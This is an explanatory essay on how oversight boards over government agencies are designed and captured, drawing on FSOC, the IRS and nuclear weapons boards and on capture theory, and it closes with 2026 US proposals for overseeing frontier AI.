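# Oversight boards for powerful agencies: how they are built, how they are captured, and what is proposed for advanced AI

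## What an oversight board is and what it can do to an agency

An oversight board is a multi-member body that supervises an agency without running it. Usually a legislature creates the board by statute, and a president or minister appoints some or all of its members. The board reads the agency's reports, questions its managers and, where the law allows, delays or cancels their decisions. American law provides for such bodies over the tax service, the consumer finance regulator and the regulator of company auditors. The agency almost always has more staff, money and information than the board, and this imbalance causes most of the difficulty in designing a board.

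### Why a legislature puts a board over an agency

Legislators cannot examine every bank or audit every tax return, so they hand the work to an agency, along with the power to make rules and punish those who break them. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) surveys the economic theory of this delegation. Most of that theory assumes that agencies often want something different from what legislators want, and that they know more than legislators about whether a problem needs regulation, which tools would work, and how hard agency staff are trying. The combination causes trouble, because an agency that shared the legislature's aims could keep its knowledge to itself without harm, and legislators could correct an agency that pursued different aims if they could see everything it did.

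Agencies do not always seek more power, and some have argued for less. An older school of economists assumed that officials try to enlarge their budgets, but Gersen finds only mixed evidence for empire building. In a case decided in 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency told the Supreme Court that it had no authority over greenhouse gases. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco, then reversed itself. A board that looks only for overreach will therefore miss an agency's failure to act.

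When an agency has an oversight board, authority runs from the legislature or president to the board, then to the agency, and then to the regulated parties. Information passes in the other direction, and some is lost at each step. A company knows its own products, the agency knows what it has managed to collect from the company, the board knows what the agency passes on, and the legislature sees a summary. A board is worth having only if it learns enough beyond what the legislature could have learned unaided to make up for creating another body that somebody has to oversee.

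Some political scientists doubt that Congress needs a board's help to control agencies. Weingast and Moran argued in 1983, from the record of the Federal Trade Commission, that Congress already controls agencies through a range of its own tools. Gersen notes that others disputed their reading of that record. If Weingast and Moran were right, a board adds less than its founders hope, and may even give legislators an excuse to stop monitoring agencies themselves.

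### Four forms of board

A coordination board consists of the heads of other agencies, with one of them or another official as chair. The standard American example is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010. *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*, a federal statute in the U.S. Code, makes the Treasury Secretary its chair and gives votes to the chairman of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, the Comptroller of the Currency and other regulators. The Director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also has a vote, and the Council can cancel the CFPB's rules. Members of such a board bring expertise and staff, but they also have their own agencies to defend.

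An independently appointed commission draws most of its members from outside government. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Service Oversight Board* provides for a nine-member board to oversee the federal tax service, including six outsiders whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Few boards fit a single type, and on this one the Treasury Secretary and the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who runs the supervised agency, also sit ex officio, meaning because of the offices they hold.

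Advisory boards can influence an agency only through their reputation. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one for a new federal AI agency in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A panel of experts would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice, and the agency would decide what to do with it.

A legislative committee lets the legislature oversee an agency through its own members, without an intermediary. It can hold hearings and shape the law under which the agency works, but its members also have to spend time on elections and other committees. They also guard their committees' authority. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe talk in Congress of a select panel or a joint committee on AI, and cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to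 protect their own jurisdictions.

### Four ways a board fails

In *Fighting Power with Power*, Bagg (2021) uses "capture" for any case in which public power serves a faction or a private actor at the public's expense, whether or not anyone intends it. When an oversight board is captured, it helps to ask who benefits, because the remedy depends on the answer.

In industry capture, the firms that the agency regulates gain influence over the board, which then presses the agency on their behalf, for instance by delaying rules they dislike. In agency capture, the board adopts the agency's views, defends its budget and explains away its mistakes. The Commissioner's seat on the tax board and the CFPB Director's vote on the Council both create a risk of agency capture, though each also adds a member who knows the agency from inside.

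Political capture occurs when a leader who appoints or can remove a board's members uses the board against its legal purpose. Under the U.S. Code, the President may remove the tax board's appointed members at will, so members who want to keep their seats have a reason to consider what the President wants to hear.

The remaining failure is lapse, in which the board stops functioning through vacancies, lack of money or disuse of its powers. This can happen without anyone intending it. The tax board has nine seats and needs five members for a quorum, so five vacancies are enough to stop it from acting. Disuse is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* reports that the Council used its formal powers to recommend reforms to agencies only once in 15 years, over money market funds in 2012. This may be lapse, but the members may also have settled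 most matters informally, and the report notes that the Council has at times coordinated what the agencies do.

A long run of approvals is also ambiguous. It could result from any of the three kinds of capture, or from a competent agency that gave its board nothing to object to. To tell which, outsiders need to know what the board had seen when it approved, who gained from the decision, and whether the members have ever refused anything.

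### The ladder of powers

Boards differ most in what they can do to an agency that disagrees with them. The table below lists their powers from weakest to strongest, and the last column is the better guide to how strong each power is.

| Power | What the board may do | What the agency can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Read what the agency sends | Choose what goes into the report |
| Inspect | Demand files, question staff, visit sites | Carry on with the decision |
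| Advise in public | Publish criticism and recommendations | Decline, and put up with the publicity |
| Review the budget | Approve or reject the agency's request | Take its case to those who vote the money |
| Delay | Hold a decision back for a limited time | Wait |
| Veto | Cancel a decision | Draft another one |
| Replace the head | Dismiss the people in charge | Very little, though the staff and their habits remain |

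Receiving reports and being able to inspect differ more than they seem to. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on emergency shutdowns of AI systems, a company would have to confirm that it had obeyed an order, and the Department of Homeland Security would then check by audit, telemetry or a site visit. Congress would get a report from the department after each order, but the bill gives Congress no new means of checking what the department reports.

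According to the U.S. Code, the tax board can review and approve the tax service's budget request, but it can only recommend that the President remove the Commissioner.

The Council can delay or veto a CFPB rule, but only under narrow conditions. Under the U.S. Code, another agency on the Council must first have tried in good faith to settle the matter with the CFPB, and must then petition within ten days of the rule's publication. The Council can impose a stay, which suspends the rule for up to 90 days from the petition. The statute is unclear about who can grant a stay, since one paragraph gives the chair that power and another requires a two-thirds vote for any decision to issue one. A set-aside, which makes the rule unenforceable, requires the votes of two thirds of the members then serving. Each member who votes for it must come from an agency that has formally found that the rule would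 endanger the banking system or the stability of the financial system. The Council therefore cannot set aside a rule merely because it is unwise. Even after a set-aside, the CFPB can start a new rulemaking.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the clearest example of an overseer with the strongest powers. It supervises the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates company auditors, so in this case the body called a board is the agency being supervised. According to a summary of the statute by the legal reference site PolicyRisk, if the board breaks the law or fails without good reason to enforce its standards, the SEC may censure it, limit its activities or, after notice and a hearing, remove its members.

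A common design flaw is to give a board a strong power without a weaker one. For example, a board that can veto an agency's rule but cannot inspect the agency must decide based on the agency's own account of the rule. Strong powers also make weak ones more effective, because an agency will answer a board's letter more carefully when the board can stop its next decision.

### The default rule

A board may also do nothing because its members disagree, run out of time or lack a quorum. The law has to include a default rule that decides whether the agency's action then goes ahead or stops.

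Unless there is a stay, the Council's members have 45 days from the petition to set the CFPB's rule aside. If they miss the deadline, the U.S. Code treats the petition as dismissed and the rule stands. Congress chose the opposite default for the audit regulator. Under the U.S. Code's *Commission oversight of the Board*, the regulator's rules generally cannot take effect without the SEC's prior approval. But the SEC handles these rules under a procedure borrowed from securities law, and the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, also allows a rule to take effect if that procedure "otherwise" permits it.

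The default rule sets what happens when a board does not act, so it determines who gains from a board that cannot function. If the agency may proceed without the board's approval, anyone who wants it unsupervised can get their way by keeping the board's seats empty. If the agency must wait for approval, its opponents can stop it the same way. Letting the agency proceed by default leaves firms under a new rule when the agency writes restrictions, but puts an unreviewed product on the market when it issues licences. A legislature therefore has to decide whether it would rather risk a harmful decision taking effect or a necessary one never doing so.

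### The design dilemma

An agency can ignore a board that can only read and advise, and suffer only some bad publicity. Stronger powers make the board harder to ignore, but each one brings it closer to running the agency. A board that can rewrite the budget, cancel any decision and dismiss the head holds the real power. It then raises the same problem the agency originally did, because it has its own aims and knows things the legislature does not.

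Bagg describes the same dilemma for the whole state. A state with too much power is dangerous because nobody outside it can resist abuse, and one with too little leaves dominant private groups free to extend their advantages. He does not think capture can ever be wholly prevented, and he recommends comparing the dangers of concrete arrangements. For boards, the useful comparison is between a given board and no board, or between two boards with different powers.

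Independence, the usual answer to the worry about a strong board, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Conti-Brown argues in *Independence and Institutional Design* that complete separation from interested parties never happens, and that a claim of independence means little until one asks "independent from whom?" He takes the question from Gilson and Kraakman's 1991 article on company boards, which found that outside directors were far more independent of the shareholders they served than of the managers they were supposed to watch. A public board can likewise be well protected from the president but dependent on the agency for all its information.

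Congress tried another solution with the Council, giving it a strong power that it can use only with a narrow finding and a large majority vote. These conditions make it hard for the Council to take over the CFPB, but they may also keep it from acting when it should.

### Why the question is live for AI

Bills and plans of 2026 would give public bodies this kind of power over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a company to shut a system down, but it creates no board to oversee the department. A bill from Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders also announced a bill to give the public a direct ownership stake in the largest AI companies, which would fall well short of a state-run project, according to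 *Bernie Sanders Proposes Bill Granting U.S. Public 50% Ownership of U.S. A.I* (Quesada, 2026). President Trump preferred a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to him and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Its first official meeting, in October, included no discussion of new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, but its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the end of the year's session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), and his party had just won both houses of Congress.

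## How capture happens and what makes it cheap or costly

Economists first studied capture in a simpler setting, where an industry tries to influence the agency that regulates it. Their explanations also apply to oversight boards because an agency, like a regulated firm, knows more than its overseer and can lose a great deal from one finding against it.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

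The best-known account of capture is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, claimed that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have linked the article with the idea ever since.

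Stigler explains capture by comparing what each side stands to gain from political effort. Suppose a policy gives a few firms a large gain and costs everyone else a few dollars. It is worthwhile for the firms to study the policy and lobby for it, but an ordinary voter would spend more than a few dollars just finding out about it. In return for a party's help, the firms provide votes, campaign money and jobs for party workers. A representative who refuses them gains little, because voters who each lose slightly from many different favours rarely form a lasting coalition. ProMarket (2021) traces part of this reasoning to Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

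Stigler's main example was import quotas on oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, although refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. Control over entry was therefore worth more to the industry than money. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since Congress created it in 1938.

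Stigler also tested the theory on the truck weight limits that 48 states set in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, especially where short rail hauls made trucks serious rivals, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. As he predicted, states allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers had more of them, rail hauls were longer and roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He conceded that the results of a second test, on when states began to license occupations, were not robust.

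He thought it useless to preach to commissioners who favoured the industry. Reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward its members for something other than serving the firms. An oversight board raises the same question of who can do its members a favour after they vote. It may be the agency, since its budget and reputation can depend on the board's findings, while each citizen loses little from a lenient finding.

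### Paying a supervisor to stay silent

Stigler wrote mostly about how industries obtain favourable laws. Jean Tirole, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), analysed what happens when an official discovers something that a firm would like to hide. In his model, a principal, such as a legislature, cannot observe an agent directly and so employs a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of a fact that the agent wants to conceal. It can hand over the proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

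If the agent gains from the supervisor's silence, it can share that gain with the supervisor. The principal can guard against this by rewarding the supervisor for disclosure at least as much as the agent can offer for silence, or by reducing what the agent gains from silence.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models the relationship between Congress, a regulatory agency and a regulated firm. It concludes that organisations should respond to capture by reducing the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. One method is to let the firm keep only a small share of any savings it makes. If the firm keeps most of its savings, it gains a lot when the regulator hides how low its costs are, so it will pay well for the regulator's silence. Reducing the firm's share makes that silence less valuable, but also gives the firm less reason to cut costs.

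*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* differs from Stigler's account in one respect. The working-paper version rejects the view that regulation simply goes to the group with the highest willingness to pay. A group's power also depends on what it wants, and groups have more power if they benefit from Congress knowing less than the industry does. This is because a supervising official who can hide evidence but not invent it can offer much less to a campaign group that wants publicity than to a firm that wants secrecy.

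The model describes agency capture when the legislature is the principal, the board is the supervisor and the agency is the agent. The agency also has an advantage in knowledge. Reeve Bull's *Combatting External and Internal Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that frontline regulators understand the rules they administer far better than any political appointee, and can use that knowledge to resist reform from above. Bull calls this internal capture. A part-time board is even further removed from the agency's files than an appointee who works there. If the agency controls all the evidence, it doesn't need to offer the board anything for its silence, because the board cannot disclose what it never learned.

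### What it costs to silence a board

This simplified example uses made-up numbers. An agency has made a serious mistake, and all ten members of its oversight board have seen the evidence. Concealment is worth S = 100 to the agency, which can offer members favours such as a future job or support for a pet project. Favours are usually worth less to the recipient than the giver spends on them, so each unit the agency spends is worth only k = 0.5 to a member. Honesty is worth w = 10 to each member, counting both conscience and reputation.

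A member will keep quiet in return for favours worth w = 10 to them, which cost the agency w/k = 20. Winning over m members therefore costs mw/k, and the agency gains from capture when this is less than S. With these numbers, it gains if it needs four members or fewer and breaks even if it needs five.

The number of members an agency must buy to capture a board depends on the board's rules. Suppose a board has ten members, each can be bought for 20, and capture is worth more than 80 but less than 200 to the agency. If any member can disclose alone, the agency must silence all ten, which costs 200, so capture fails. If the board needs seven votes to act, the agency can block it by buying four members for 80, so capture pays. In general, n − q + 1 members can block a board of n members that needs q votes to act. If one superior commands all ten members, the agency has to win over only that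 person, which costs 20 if the superior has the same price as everyone else.

The table adds some variations.

| Arrangement | People to win over | Cost to the agency | Gain from concealment | Does capture pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member can disclose alone | 10 | 200 | 100 | No |
| Six of ten must vote to act | 5 | 100 | 100 | Breaks even |
| Seven of ten must vote to act | 4 | 80 | 100 | Yes |
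| One superior commands all ten | 1 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| Any member can disclose, higher stakes | 10 | 200 | 250 | Yes |
| Any member can disclose, favours worth their full cost (k = 1) | 10 | 100 | 100 | Breaks even |
| Seven of ten, lower stakes | 4 | 80 | 70 | No |
| Seven of ten, each bought member expects a penalty of 5 | 4 | 120 | 100 | No |

Even the best voting rule can fail when the stakes are high. If concealment is worth 250 to the agency, it can silence all ten members and still gain. Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to lower the stakes. Cutting them to 70 protects a board that needs seven votes, without changing its members or procedure.

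Capture is cheap when a board's information comes from a single source, however many members the board has. If only one member has seen the evidence, the agency pays 20 to silence that member. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied splitting regulatory tasks and monitoring among several regulators, each of whom might be corrupt. Each regulator then has less room for abuse, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent, provided that regulators make only "safe" corrupt offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. In the example, if a second board has its own copy of the evidence, the agency must silence that board's members too. Giving each board half of a proof could instead make capture easier, because the agency might then need to silence only one board.

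Future jobs raise k because a company that hires a former official gets an employee for its money. The job may cost the company little more than an ordinary salary but be worth a great deal to the person hired. At k = 1, the agency or its allies could silence all ten members for 100, half the original price.

A board member who sells a vote risks no punishment if nobody outside ever sees what the members knew. If the member instead has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed and would lose 50, the expected loss is 5, and the member will ask for favours worth 15. That is too much for a buyer who needs four votes. *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) examines one source of exposure, a public hearing where advocacy groups can challenge a regulator who may have sided with the industry. How much the hearing helps depends on how effective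 those groups are.

A large board whose members share a superior can be as easy to capture as a small one. If the same president can dismiss all ten agency heads on a board, a single decision may be enough to silence them. When the president is also the party with an interest in silencing them, this is political capture.

The arithmetic assumes that all members are equally hard to win over and decide separately. In practice an agency would approach the most willing members first. The rest may then become easier to win over, because someone who believes the vote is already lost gains little by holding out. If the rules let any member disclose, one honest member can still make the matter public after all the others have given in. But a mistaken or resentful member could also release information that should stay secret, and disclosure alone does not stop the agency's decision.

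### Capture through culture and status

Every member described so far knew that silence was wrong and demanded payment for it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes officials who come to share an industry's views without being paid to. Its opening case began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the lawsuit, the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That placed the fees under the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had its card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

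An honest official could have favoured freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules, since this might have lowered the cost of credit. Kwak therefore does not treat the case as proof of corruption. He suggests that officials so often sided with the banks on questions where reasonable people could disagree because officials more readily accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social networks.

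Kwak cites an experiment in which trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random. In another experiment, people playing a bargaining game made better offers to players labelled "stars", even though the label was effectively random. These studies show that arbitrary groupings affect behaviour, but they did not test regulators making decisions with large consequences. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by the team setting up the CFPB. An employee of the bank's regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook the employee for a member of the CFPB team.

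In the worked example, cultural capture reduces w. A member who believes the agency is right does not see silence as dishonest, and so stays silent without being paid. Penalties and bans on payment then have little effect. Letting any member disclose alone also fails if all ten share the agency's outlook, as they may if they come from the same profession and hear the same briefings. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. A board could likewise recruit some members from groups harmed by the agency's mistakes.

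The theory is hard to test. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes, and that it is hard to find data on matters such as whether regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

### Evidence from the revolving door

Moves between government and industry are easier to observe than shared beliefs. Kwak cites a count of 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. The count shows how common these moves were, but not whether they changed any decisions.

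*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) compared lobbyists' revenue before and after the US senator they had once worked for left office, and found that it fell by 24 per cent. Lobbyists keep their expertise when a senator leaves, so the fall suggests that clients had been paying for access, though it does not show that the access changed any law.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares how American patent examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers and were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. Later inventors cited these patents less, a sign of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann regard the results as suggestive of capture.

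*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the evidence suggested that lawyers who left for private practice had enforced the law more vigorously, which fits the idea that lawyers pursue cases hard to show off their skill. There were some signs, however, that lawyers based in Washington went easy on defendants to please future employers.

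These results can be consistent if employers want different things. A company gains directly when an examiner grants it a patent, and few outsiders review any single grant. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC has reason to hire a lawyer who has shown skill in open court. None of the studies examined members of oversight boards, whose situation could resemble either case. A cooling-off period, which makes officials wait before joining an industry, removes the reward for leniency but may also deter skilled people from serving.

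### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too easily. They define capture as an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, an investigator should first state what the public interest required, specifically enough that the claim could be disproved. The investigator should then show that policy shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

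In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the "railroad view of things". His letter records only one interested observer's prediction, though scholars have repeatedly used it as evidence that the railroads captured the commission.

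Carpenter and Moss also object to Stigler's later advice to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained. They cite the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) relays two examples from Sam Peltzman that illustrate the problem. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms drove many smaller banks out of business. Large firms gained an advantage in both cases, but that alone does not show that they designed the rules.

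The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out for decades. Carpenter and Moss consider it probably the closest American case of capture, but it does not quite meet their standard because they find it hard to establish that the airlines' own actions caused the policy. They admit that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss some capture. Cultural capture is especially likely to be missed, since an industry can influence officials without a plan that anyone could document.

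They also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but some benefit remains. Moss and Carpenter conclude from the studies in their volume that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". A board that the agency has weakly captured may therefore still be worth keeping, because it still provides some restraint.

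Anyone who accuses a board of capture should have all the evidence that Carpenter and Moss demand, but the people designing a board can add safeguards without evidence that capture has occurred. Because an accusation would need proof, they also have reason to require records of what the members knew, how they voted and whom they met.

### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

Early evidence about AI consists largely of informed opinion. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, the management of information in nine, and influence through status, much as Kwak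 describes it, in seven. The experts worried mainly that AI would escape regulation, or that the rules would be weak or would favour some goals at the expense of others.

The study's seventeen interviews can identify possible channels of influence, but they cannot measure how much any of them changed policy. The study also predates the bills of 2026, which show that AI companies had not kept emergency shutdowns or a pause in development off the congressional agenda. But if agenda-setting matters as much as the experts believed, companies may shape a board's powers before it has any members, and no voting rule can prevent that.

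### When influence improves regulation

Some industry influence is beneficial. A regulator that refused to listen to companies would make avoidable mistakes, and Bull argues that any accountable government has to tolerate some capture. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) presents a formal model of this argument, in which an industry can shift a regulator's preferences in two ways. One is pure rent-seeking, which only moves the regulator toward the industry's view. The other also produces information that reduces uncertainty about a policy's effects. Because the industry hopes to persuade the regulator, it produces more information than it otherwise would.

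In Tai's model, a legislature sometimes does better with a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than the legislature is, but whom the industry can sway through work that improves the rule. The regulator's initial opposition offsets the later shift toward the industry, so this regulator can serve the legislature better than one who shares its views and is immune to influence. This conflicts with a common assumption in the research Gersen surveys that legislators delegate to agencies sympathetic to their aims. A legislature could apply Tai's result to a board by appointing members who are sceptical of the agency but willing to change their minds when it produces good evidence.

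Tai illustrates this argument by comparing two SEC rulemakings, which are too few to show how often influence improves a rule. His defence also covers only influence that brings useful information. The favours in the worked example are given in exchange for silence, so they leave the legislature knowing less.

Kwak describes an SEC decision in which the bargain failed even though the regulator gained access to information. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they needed, which allowed them to borrow more. In return, the SEC gained new powers to oversee the banks, but it left those powers essentially unused. The kind of influence Tai describes can help only if the overseer uses the information it receives and is able to check it. When the agency is a board's only source, members cannot tell whether a briefing that changed their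 minds also improved their decision.

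## The chair and the member agencies

An oversight board usually discusses a problem only after someone puts it on the agenda. That person is often the chair, who may have one vote like every other member but also decides when the board meets and what its staff work on. Coordination boards are more complicated because their members run their own agencies and may all answer to the same superior.

### How a chair can outweigh a majority

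A made-up example shows how much the agenda can matter. A board of nine decides how many times a year an agency must inspect each site, currently two. One member's ideal number is 2, another's is 3, and so on up to 10, and each votes for whichever option is closer to their ideal. If any member can propose any number, the board should settle on 6, the middle member's choice, because a majority prefers it to any other number.

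Now suppose that only the chair can put a proposal to the vote and nobody can amend it. A chair who wants ten inspections can propose nine. The five members whose ideals run from six to ten will vote for it, because nine is closer to what they want than two. A chair who is content with two inspections schedules no vote. The same nine people can therefore end up with two inspections or nine, depending on who is chair.

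The chair loses this advantage if other members can force a vote. Under the Financial Stability Oversight Council's (2010) rules of organisation, as amended, the chair calls meetings and may prepare the agenda. But a majority of the voting members can also call a meeting, and members can vote in writing between meetings.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council, sets its agenda in practice, and the Council's priorities follow the Secretary's. Steven Mnuchin reportedly testified in 2019 that climate change fell outside the Council's purview. Under his successor, Janet Yellen, the Council made climate change a major focus and set up two committees on it. Under Scott Bessent, the Council disbanded both committees in September 2025. Other members also changed between administrations, so the chair may not have been the only cause of these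 reversals.

Members who want to challenge the chair need somebody to draft an alternative, but the chair directs the Council's staff. A majority must approve the executive director and the legal counsel, but the chair can hire everyone else. The Council works from the Treasury's address in Washington and had the equivalent of only 36 full-time staff in the 2024 financial year. Other agencies can lend it employees. Under the U.S. Code, these employees report to the Council while their home agencies pay them. Under the Council's rules, the chair proposes the budget and a majority adopts it, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the Treasury Secretary sets it.

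The chair also has smaller powers that could make dissent harder. A member needs the chair's consent to join a meeting by telephone, and the chair decides what to redact from the minutes. But the Financial Stability Oversight Council gives every voting member access to all its records and the right to ask its staff for briefings.

The chair can veto some decisions. The Council can place a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but the U.S. Code requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's. With ten members serving, that means seven votes, and even nine are not enough if the chair refuses. Releasing a company from supervision requires the same vote. The chair can therefore keep the current list of supervised companies even if every other member objects, but needs six other votes to change it.

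### Who sits on the Financial Stability Oversight Council

The Council has ten voting and five non-voting members.

| Member | Vote | How the member gets the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary, as chair | Yes | Ex officio |
| Heads of the Federal Reserve Board, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, CFPB, SEC, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Federal Housing Finance Agency and National Credit Union Administration | Yes | Ex officio |
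| Independent insurance expert | Yes | The President appoints, with the Senate's consent, for six years |
| Directors of the Office of Financial Research and the Federal Insurance Office | No | Ex officio |
| One state regulator each for insurance, banking and securities | No | State regulators in each field choose, for two years |

The Treasury's influence extends beyond the chair, since both non-voting directors run offices inside the Treasury. The Treasury also proposed the Council, in a 2009 white paper.

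The CFPB's Director gains protection from having a seat. Cancelling a CFPB rule takes two-thirds of the members in office, which is seven votes when all ten seats are full, so any four members can block a cancellation. The Director therefore needs only three allies. If the Director had no seat, six of the other nine members could cancel the rule, and the CFPB would need four allies to stop them. Because the threshold counts everyone in office, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against cancellation.

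Several member agencies have a commission or board at the top, and the law requires some of these bodies to include members of both parties. A majority of commissioners usually has to approve a new rule within such an agency, but the agency's head votes on the Council at his or her sole discretion. SEC commissioners other than the chair reportedly complained in 2014 that they had no access to Council meetings. A bill that later passed the House would have given them all seats on the Council but kept one vote per agency.

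This difference matters when an agency head disagrees with colleagues. In 2012 the Council made its only formal recommendation to an agency, on money market funds. The SEC's chair reportedly requested it because most SEC commissioners would not vote for the reforms. The SEC later regulated the funds. An agency head can thus use a coordination board to pressure their own agency as well as to defend it.

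### Who sits on the Nuclear Weapons Council

The Nuclear Weapons Council is a joint body of the Departments of Defense and Energy. It reviews the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that develops and maintains American nuclear warheads. Under the U.S. Code, it has six members. Five are from the Defense Department: the under secretaries for acquisition, research and policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the commander of the country's nuclear forces. The sixth is the head of the NNSA.

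The under secretary for acquisition normally chairs the Council. When a matter mainly concerns the Energy Department, the head of the NNSA chairs instead, but a majority of the Council decides whether a matter qualifies. The NNSA's head therefore needs at least three Pentagon votes to take the chair. A risk of this arrangement is that the head of the supervised agency can chair a meeting about that agency's work.

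Congress has gradually reduced the Energy Department's influence on the Council. In 1986 the Council had three members, one of them from Energy, and every seat added since has gone to the Pentagon. The staff director is also a Pentagon official. The Energy Secretary could once name an acting director if the post stayed empty for more than six months, but Congress removed this right in December 2025, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Council*.

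The Pentagon can outvote the NNSA five to one, but the Council usually works by consensus. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Council* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how issues reached the members. A working-level group analysed each issue and passed it to a committee of senior executives, which prepared a package for the Council's decision. Issues moved between these levels by consensus. Officials told the auditors that the Council could coordinate the two departments but could not direct the work of either. Consensus gives the NNSA more influence than its one vote in six would, but it also means that subordinates may settle a disagreement before the members hear of it.

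GAO found that NNSA budget and programme evaluation officials generally did not attend committee meetings because the agency's own committee members decided whether to invite them. In 2019 Congress required budget and cost officials from both departments and the White House to attend meetings of the Council and its senior committee as advisers. The terms reproduced in the U.S. Code still allow the chair to exclude any of them from a particular meeting because of classified information or other urgent circumstances.

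The Pentagon members now have the same conflict of interest that the NNSA's head has always had. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* that the Council once reviewed only the NNSA's plans and budget, but the law of December 2025 extended its reviews to the military departments. Five of its six members therefore now review programmes in their own department.

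### Agency heads as overseers

Ex officio members already know the field and have access to other officials. They cost little because they draw no extra pay. They can also lend the board expertise that it could not afford to hire. For example, the Nuclear Weapons Council has asked the Pentagon's programme evaluation office to assess parts of the NNSA's weapons work. When members agree on a measure, each can start carrying it out in their own agency, although the money market case shows that an agency head who shares power with other commissioners can promise little on the agency's behalf.

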